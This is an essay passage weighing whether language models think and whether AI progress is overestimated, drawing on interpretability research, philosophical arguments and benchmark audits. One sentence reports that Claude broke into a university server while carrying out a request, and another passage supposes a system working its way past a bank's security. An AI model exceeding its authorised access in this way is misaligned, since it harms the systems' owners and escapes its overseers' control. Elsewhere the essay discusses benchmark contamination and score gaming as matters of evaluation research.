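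The autumn's results refuted some of the summer's doubts. In July Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because models fill gaps with plausible-sounding padding. The Riemann proof is far longer, and it passed Lean, which does not accept padding. Gowers's observation that the machines' best results were mostly examples also needs revising. The Riemann proof is hard to describe as a search for an example, though one could argue that the Unique Games proof is one, since proving that a problem is NP-hard means constructing a translation into it from another hard problem.

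### What machines have not yet done

Keller, Khot and Riemann posed the three problems, and people decided to give them to machines. Buzzard told Fortune in July that when people have asked machines to pose questions, the questions have been boring, obviously true or obviously false. In August, Collas (2026) wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that no system yet decides which definitions are worth making, although he "would not bet against scale".

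There are small exceptions. Anthropic told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude chose to work on the more manageable question of how many zeros lie on the critical line. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April) describes another case. Mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them step by step, to find large values of a certain quantity in structures that describe the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Its program built high-dimensional cubes that had gone unnoticed in these structures for fifty years, but the mathematicians had to study the program to recognise the cubes and see why they mattered.

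A machine that was poor at judging which questions are interesting would be bad at directing mathematical research. This weakness matters less if the machine already has a goal, because the goal determines which questions it needs to answer. A system trying to get past a bank's security has to find useful smaller problems to solve along the way, as a model does when it constructs a long proof, but it doesn't have to judge whether the overall problem is interesting.

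Deutsch's followers can still say that a proof is not an explanation, and that no machine has produced anything like evolution or relativity. They are right, though only this part of his view survives. Mathew's missing "why" and Moshkovitz's unreadable paper both support it. But people produce very few theories of that importance in a century, so a machine's failure to produce one in its first year of serious research is weak evidence that it never will. The Unique Games code might be a more modest case. If mathematicians come to understand it and use it to solve other problems, it will resemble the cap-set method that Gowers chose as his standard. A machine could also do a lot of harm without a deep theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works.

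The lack of a checker may be a more serious limit. Claude could discard 650 failed ideas because it was possible to tell that they had failed. If one idea in a thousand is good, a perfect checker will find it, but a checker that also wrongly approves 5 per cent of the bad ideas will approve about fifty of those, so an approved idea has only about a 2 per cent chance of being good. Outside mathematics, checks are often slower and less reliable than that. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and points out that physicists ultimately need experiments to choose between consistent theories.

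Politics and war are harder still, because a strategist may get only one attempt and may never learn why it failed. People have the same difficulty, but machines' success in mathematics is little evidence that they would handle it better than people do. Someone breaking into computers, however, finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. Models had begun to produce new results in the neighbouring field of cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. Schneier on Security mentions two that Anthropic published in July.

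## Do today's language models think?

A mathematician who spends a month on a proof is thinking. If a language model finds the same proof in an afternoon, whether it is thinking depends partly on what "thinking" means and partly on what happens inside the model, which researchers have only begun to find out.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues make the best-known recent case that today's language models think, or come close to it, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). The four authors include philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They argue that these models already have general intelligence, and that people should credit machines with understanding on the same kind of evidence they use for one another.

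### The case in *Nature*

The argument starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the article, explains that this requires doing well in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. The system does not have to be perfect or master every subject, since no person meets that standard, and it does not have to work like a brain.

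Chen and his colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Turing's game tests. In March 2025 other researchers at the same university found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen and his colleagues held that models had reached the first two tiers. The proofs of autumn 2026 arguably take them into the third, at least in mathematics.

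The step from this evidence to intelligence is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. In the same way, if the pavement is wet and every roof is dripping, it has probably rained, although somebody could have used a hose. People make the same kind of inference about each other. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the article's remark that nobody peers inside other people's heads to verify that they understand.

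If the argument works, the nearness claim is already true of human-level machines. That would not establish the first step of Grace's argument, which needs systems more capable than the most capable human. Chen complains that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

Chen and his colleagues answer ten objections, some better than others. One objection is that language models have no body. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But Hawking had a body and learned about the world with it. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, also noticed that the definition seems to shift. Chen and his colleagues measure machines against what humans can do, but they treat it as a bias in favour of humans to require the abilities that need a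 body. They could say that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but they would have to argue for that.

Another objection is that language models have no world model, meaning an internal picture of how things are and how they work. The article requires only that a system can predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example that a glass that would break if dropped on tiles would not break on a cushion. Searle would deny that giving the right answers amounts to understanding glass, but this seems a reasonable standard for capability.

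The article concedes that models do not set their own goals or start acting without a prompt, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise even though it spoke only when asked. The comparison seems right about intelligence, but it is less reassuring about risk, since Claude was carrying out a request when it broke into the university's server.

One reply to the objection that models often state falsehoods with confidence is that people have false memories and biases too. That is true, but another commenter observed that a professor can usually say which of her answers she is unsure of, and that she is probably wrong more often on those.

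Children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas models need vast amounts of text. Chen and his colleagues argue that this difference doesn't count against the models, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. Their argument works for chess but less well for general intelligence, which includes the ability to learn an unfamiliar job quickly.

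### Should a machine get the same benefit of the doubt?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the same comment thread that behaviour cannot define intelligence. A look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Covering every 100-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10<sup>470</sup> entries, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant, because the example shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence.

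He is right about that, but an inference to the best explanation does not need a guarantee. A language model is far too small to be such a table, so it must work out most of its replies in some more compact way, and the question is how. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be of manageable size, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

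His argument about background knowledge is harder to answer. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that something in a grocery shop is fruit. If the shopper knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and wanting a closer look would not be prejudice. Similarly, developers have trained language models on an enormous quantity of human writing, so humanlike writing from a model is weaker evidence of a humanlike mind than such writing from a person, though it is still evidence of capability.

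In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism of language models is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He points out that people designed these models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, whereas people did not design human minds and do not fully understand how they work. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but thinks that to establish it, somebody would have to show that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

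It would be strange to deny that a system is intelligent because people understand how it works. By that standard, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Prediction is also only what training rewards, which doesn't tell us how a model predicts. Evolution rewarded human brains for leaving descendants, but that doesn't explain how a person does long division. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly warns against treating next-token prediction as a complete account of a model's cognition. He is equally critical of people who take fluent style as a sign of beliefs and desires.

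In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on benchmarks does not show this. Developers can train models for the tests, and some test questions may already be in the training data. They cite a 1964 psychology experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs containing people from other photographs. The pigeons also succeeded on new photographs, but this does not show that they could reason about people in any other setting.

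They also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when they had been told that the matter was uncertain. A test of the ratings alone would not have shown this important difference.

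This is a good reason to test systems on unfamiliar and messy tasks, and it counts against quickly inferring generality from high scores. Some of the supporting evidence has weakened. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the models' mathematical results mainly recombine existing techniques, but that claim was easier to defend in early 2026, before the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. They also infer too much when they conclude that behaviour gives no insight into the process behind it, since the models' behaviour on uncertain cases revealed the difference.

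### Looking inside the network

The critic who asked to see the lines of a program that constitute thought also complains that nobody has started from the known principles of a computer program and shown, step by step, that thinking follows. He does not ask for such a demonstration for people, because nobody knows the corresponding principles for the brain. He thinks there is nothing left to discover about programs, and he describes what AI does as tallying which words follow which and choosing frequent combinations.

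A language model could not predict text well just by tallying word sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible sequences of five words, so most of the longer sequences that a user might type have never occurred before and have no tally. A network has to generalise from the sequences in its training data, using weights that nobody wrote. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that researchers understand the chips, the software and the goal of the training very well, but are still studying what procedure the weights carry out.

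The field that studies this is called mechanistic interpretability. Its most reliable methods are experiments in which researchers change something inside a model and see how the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, illustrates one of them with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers run the model normally and record its internal activity. They then scramble the input so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", restore the original activity at one place in the network, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. If it recovers substantially, that place helps carry the fact. Another method is to switch off a component and see which abilities suffer.

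These experiments mostly concern single facts, while thinking involves moving from one thing to the next. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), researchers looked for such movements in three steps:

1. They trained a second, simpler network to redescribe the model's activity on reasoning problems as a small number of active "concepts", with only about 5 per cent of the available ones active at a time. Nobody told it which concepts to look for.
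2. They took the 64 leading concepts for each type of problem and used an algorithm to work out which depended on which. The resulting map was sparse, with 5 to 6 per cent of the possible links.
3. They intervened on concepts inside the model to see whether those that the map marked as influential really did affect many others.

On three sets of reasoning problems, the maps picked out the influential concepts significantly better than the alternatives tested. *From Outcome to Representation* (Ren, 2026) works in the other direction, starting from whether the final answer was right and tracing the credit back through the whole chain of reasoning. This method finds small groups of internal components that are associated with particular reasoning behaviours, and adjusting them changes how well the model reasons.

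This is part of what the critic asked for, an account of some intermediate steps between question and answer, with experimental evidence that the steps make a difference. It does not show that the steps amount to thought, and no experiment could do so without a definition of thought. The findings are some evidence that models think if thinking means going from one internal representation to another in a way that depends on what they represent, but not if it means having experiences. The maps also cover only a tiny part of what happens in a model, and labels such as "concept" are the researchers' interpretation. Keller and Eisenmann say that the field is still far from explaining everything models do.

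### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang offer an argument that models do not think at all. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, combine two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Nothing can be both rational and not rational, so if both premises are true, ChatGPT does not think. A subject is rational in this sense if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it arrives at.

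They defend the first premise by imagining a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support one another. They argue that it would be better to conclude that this is not a thinker than that it is an extraordinarily bad one. Their claim is about thinkers by and large, so the ordinary mistakes that psychologists have documented in people don't count against it.

The second premise depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang think its starting beliefs could only be about patterns among words, such as that "Paris" often comes after "the capital of France is". A conclusion about the city of Paris would not follow from that. A model that drew one would be confusing words with the things they stand for, like somebody who reasons that Paris must be small because "Paris" has only five letters. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would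 be thinking only about words.

This seems too strict. Somebody who has never left her village can learn from books that Paris is the capital of France. Her evidence is about what people have written, but it is good evidence about France, because people mostly write that sentence when they know it is true. The experiments on the Space Needle also suggest that some of a model's activity carries information about where things are, not just about words, though philosophers disagree about whether carrying such information amounts to having a belief.

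Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue against the first premise instead. They point out that being irrational consists in making incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and making inferences is a kind of thinking, so if a model is irrational, it thinks. Their examples include lionesses that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes cannot kick. If a storm leaves the sand slightly too shallow and a lioness attacks anyway, she gets kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

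The example shows that a thinker can be wrong on a particular occasion, which Stoljar and Zhang accept, but their claim is about a creature whose beliefs never support its conclusions. It is less clear that such a creature makes inferences at all, since nothing would distinguish its bad inferences from a random succession of states. The first premise may therefore survive, and the second looks like the better one to reject.

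### Thinking by association

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager also suggest that models might be neither rational nor irrational. People do not always move from one thought to another by inference. The word "Paris" may bring France to mind simply because the two ideas have often occurred together. They argue that if models think, they probably do so only by this kind of association.

One test for telling association from inference comes from psychology. Suppose somebody eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and is violently sick. Afterwards the smell makes her feel ill, even when she is told that the fish was fine and the sauce was poisoned. An association like this does not respond to reasons. It changes through extinction, when one thing keeps occurring without the other, or through counterconditioning, when one thing acquires the opposite emotional charge. A belief she had reached by inference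 should change when she learns about the poison. So if the only direct ways of changing a model's transitions are extinction and counterconditioning, its thinking is probably associative.

They consider four ways of changing what a model does:

- **More training on text.** A model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously". After training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will stop. They count this as extinction.
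- **Training on feedback.** If a model tells users that their questions are stupid and human raters give those replies low scores, it will gradually stop. They count this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing the settings.** Raising the "temperature" makes a model choose less likely words more often. They compare this to putting electrodes in somebody's brain, which would disturb any kind of thinking and so says nothing about which kind was there.
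- **Chatting with it.** A user can give a model a reason, and the model's next answer often takes account of it.

Most of the argument is meant to show that chatting with a language model is not rational persuasion, although it looks like it. A reason can move someone only if she believes it. On this view, a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. If so, nothing a user types can become one of the model's beliefs, and the model cannot act on it as a reason.

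This is the weakest part of the argument. Lin distinguishes between what a model stores in its weights and what it holds in its context, the text it is processing. A statement in the context can change everything the model goes on to write. Similarly, a man with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories, but he can follow an argument while it is in front of him and change his mind because of it. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs, but they do not explain why a model could not make a passing judgement while its weights stay the same.

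Whether today's language models think may depend on what the thinker is supposed to be. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since one model may be carrying on countless separate conversations. If the thinker is the set of weights, a conversation doesn't change it, but if the thinker is the model running in one conversation, its present state includes everything said so far. The choice seems to matter a good deal, though Gottlieb and his colleagues mention the issue and hope it makes no difference.

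They also discuss a case that fits their view badly. Somebody shows a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. The model answers 9, which follows from the rule "double it and add one", though the list may be new to it. They grant that this does not look much like associative learning. It looks like inference, and they exclude it mainly because of their view about where beliefs must be stored.

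Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager deny that calling a mind associative implies that it is inferior, and their argument does not limit what such a mind could do.

### What failures prove

Other critics argue from what models get wrong. Children of about five can usually pass a false-belief test, which requires them to predict that a person will look for an object where he last saw it, even though someone has since moved it. GPT-4, a 2023 model, did about as well as six-year-olds on forty new tests of this kind. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such tests. One test describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and asks what a person who finds it will believe is inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the slightly older GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person could not see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report that many mistakes of this sort disappeared when later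 researchers spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. The models had apparently failed to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, so these mistakes were poor evidence about whether they could keep track of beliefs.

The most widely discussed argument from failure comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long workings before answering, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small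 boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

The researchers ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As they approached that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter workings, although they had plenty of tokens left. Adding a complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt made almost no difference, even though the model then only had to carry it out.

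Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, answered within days. He gave most of the credit for the writing to the language model Claude Opus, which he would have listed as first author if the rules had allowed it. His reply makes three main points:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing at something impossible.
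- Models sometimes stopped writing out moves on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and her colleagues later dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They pointed out that the models had already begun to fail at sizes well within their limits. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, and making a wrong move is different from deciding to stop. They also replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

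Lawsen's paper contains another explanation, which fits the Tower of Hanoi results better than the idea that models chose to stop. If a model gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time and needs ten tokens for each move, it will solve the five-disk puzzle 73 per cent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8 per cent of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 28,000 attempts. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, though the model's accuracy per token is the same at every size. This would also explain why including the method in the prompt did not help, since a method does not prevent slips. A person writing out the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle without a board would probably make a slip too, and we would not conclude from it that she had not been thinking.

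Slips do not explain the failure on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, so a model with the same reliability would complete it about 90 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about four moves before it broke a rule, although it could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing during training. If so, its skill depended heavily on familiarity, a weakness that Lawsen's objections do not account for.

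That weakness shows that the models of early 2025 planned badly in some unfamiliar situations, but it does not show that they never reasoned, any more than a person's failure at the same puzzle would. The paper concludes that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity, which is a more careful claim than its title makes. The weakness is also limited evidence about later models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to write in 2026 has vastly more steps than any of these puzzles, although Claude had Lean to catch its mistakes and the models in Apple's experiment had no checker.

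## Has the field overestimated its progress?

Models' results on Apple's puzzles were a poor guide to what models could do a year later, which shows the risk of judging machines by their present failures. AI researchers are better known for the opposite mistake of expecting too much from early successes. They have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and the first deadlines passed long ago.

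### Deadlines that passed

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. If Quanta Magazine is right that a May 2026 proof was the first by AI to have historical significance, the theorem came almost sixty years late.

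Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Three years later, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said it had misquoted him.

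Those predictions may not have been typical. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, most thought machines with adult human-level intelligence were at least fifty years away.

Hubert Dreyfus called the reasoning behind the bold predictions the "first-step fallacy", an idea he took from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that, after early success at a task, any improvement to a program brings it closer to intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Around 1970, for example, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss simulated toy blocks in ordinary English and rearrange them. It worked because its world contained little besides blocks, and nobody managed to extend the method to the real world.

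Dreyfus was right that the inference is invalid, but its conclusion can still be true. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, and less than sixteen years later two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic. Nobody could have told from the length of the first flight whether it was like the monkey's climb or was the start of long-distance aviation. That depended on whether the same principles would work over longer distances.

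In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of the decade in which they were made, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but a weaker reason to think that human-level AI is far away, because any technology that takes longer than people hoped will arrive after a string of failed forecasts.

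### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have also underestimated machines. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do by June 2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7 per cent, but the best model scored 50.3 per cent.

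In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 claim that machines could never master dialogue also looks less plausible now.

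Overly bold forecasts were mostly about machines that could do everything, while overly cautious ones were about particular tests. Both mistakes may come from believing that the tests require general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Someone who believes that a test requires general intelligence will be surprised when a machine passes it, and will then expect too much from the machine.

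### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks people who warn of superintelligence have come to take it on faith. He complains that in an hour-long interview Yudkowsky never explained how people would build such a machine. Newport compares this to a bioethics conference lecture on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, where the audience would want to know why the speaker thought anyone was about to clone one.

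Newport also says that these writers spent years asking what would happen *if* a superintelligence existed, and that after ChatGPT came out, many of them began to ask what would happen *when* one did, without having found a new argument. That may be true of some people, but explaining why they hold the belief doesn't show that it is false.

The Tyrannosaurus comparison is persuasive partly because there is a known obstacle to cloning one. DNA decays, and the oldest recovered is about two million years old, while the last Tyrannosaurus died about 66 million years ago. Critics of machine intelligence have looked for a comparable obstacle, but their arguments from Gödel's theorem, complexity and intractability do not establish one. A safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence replies to Newport in the comments. He or she says talks about fences would be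 quite reasonable if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal and disagreed mainly about how soon they would succeed. But another commenter points out that reading minds should also be physically possible, and nobody seems close to doing it. The lack of a known obstacle is much better evidence that machine intelligence is possible than that it is near.

Newport's most substantial point is about self-improvement. He says that almost everyone, when pressed, falls back on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. But he argues that nobody knows how to make present systems build cutting-edge successors on their own, and that in late 2025 the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. Whether they still struggle depends on how well models do at real work, and the usual evidence for this is their scores on standard tests.

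### SWE-bench Verified

For two years the best-known test of programming ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects. Each problem is a bug or missing feature that somebody reported and somebody else fixed. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its fix satisfies the project's automatic tests, which the model cannot see.

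OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying engineers to remove bad problems from an older version of the test. In February 2026 it announced that it would stop using the scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent.

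Most of the flawed tests were too narrow. One rejected correct fixes unless they contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. Others were too wide and checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

The company also found contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had got into the models' training data. It used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini did so for one problem from its identification number alone.

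Contamination raises scores. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of unfamiliar problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68 per cent, because it gets the memorised fifth right and 60 per cent of the rest.

The flawed tests, found in 82 problems (59.4 per cent of those audited), lower scores. If those problems are impossible without inside knowledge and the other 418 are sound, a model that had never seen the benchmark could score at most 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier, so progress may have looked slow partly because few solvable problems were left. Landgrebe and Smith say the benchmark overstated what models could do, but the audit found errors that raised scores as well as errors that lowered them, and it doesn't establish which had the larger effect.

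### Goodhart's law

Landgrebe and Smith see the episode as an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments used them for control. In its familiar form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, pupils who read widely do well in vocabulary tests, but if a school's funding depends on the test, its teachers can raise the marks by drilling the words that usually come up. The marks then become a worse measure of how much the pupils read.

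Developers can make progress look greater than it is by training on problems like those in the test, or by choosing which results to publish. Landgrebe and Smith cite research on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. The research found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and luck moves each score up or down a little, the best of the ten scores will usually be too high.

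Nobody can easily correct for all this. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination works reliably in every case. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that training for the tests has become more common as the financial stakes have risen.

But Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't confirm their view that AGI is impossible. They accept that the audits don't settle whether models have the capability, and that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

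They also predict that if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material held back from training, and nobody can optimise for them, the results will show that machines cannot cope with what is absent from their training data. The autumn's mathematical proofs already count against this prediction, and ordinary paid work is a broader test of it.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work from freelancers and gave the same assignments to AI agents. The 240 projects include architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent developers from training on the answers.

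Each agent gets the client's brief and any accompanying files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". Judging the whole piece of work makes it harder for an agent to pass by satisfying a checklist while producing something no client would want.

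In October 2025 the best agent automated six projects, or 2.5 per cent of the total. It earned about 1.2 per cent of the total fees, so its successes were mostly on cheaper jobs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a best rate of 16.1 per cent eight months later. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2.

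This is strong evidence that models have got better at more than taking tests. It also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, although the index doesn't fully meet their conditions. Its projects are not constantly renewed, and developers can train models on similar kinds of work.

In 2025 the evaluators found that 45.6 per cent of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete and 17.6 per cent included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents made many mistakes because they could not check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or a game from different angles. By mid-2026 some failures were subtler. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the three-dimensional model that the picture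 was supposed to show was still flawed.

Some of these failures matter little for the argument about risk, since a machine that cannot design a ring might still be good at breaking into computers. Difficulty noticing its own mistakes matters more, because it would also spoil a long plan. That difficulty might be temporary, but the overall score doesn't measure how much of it remains.

The 41.3 per cent is not a percentage of human intelligence. A second professional given the same briefs would probably lose some of the comparisons too, so human level on the index may be well below 100 per cent. But Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, and they say an agent with a perfect score might still be worse than people at those.

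The scoring may also become less certain. In 2025 the human evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly all the work failed. Replacing them with AI judges would make the scoring worse. According to The Decoder, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did, because judging the work requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. If a developer trained its models to score well with such a judge, the scores would become an even poorer measure of the work, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

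### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures them by their "time horizon". Its researchers time people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. The choice of success rate matters because projects often involve several tasks. If a project consists of five independent tasks, a model that succeeds at each 50 per cent of the time will complete the project about 3 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds at each 80 per cent of the time will complete it about 33 per cent of the time.

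*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon had been doubling every four months, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially when METR updated the measure in November. The new version includes tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

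The difference plausibly comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but much harder when success is vague or takes years to show, as in choosing a research direction. The tests that are easiest to run therefore tend to cover the work that is easiest to train models to do, so anyone who judges general progress by those tests will overestimate it.

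Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met about 65 per cent of the requirements on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with six models, including newer ones, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two results are consistent, because a research plan that misses a third of its requirements may be useless.

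In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show the same gap. The length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had implied, and Naam thinks the gap is widening. If he is right, forecasters who extended METR's curve have set their dates too early. But he calls the models' real abilities impressive, and they are growing, so his argument makes the nearness claim less urgent but does not refute it.

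### What experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed the research community for a 2025 report on the future of the field. It got 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

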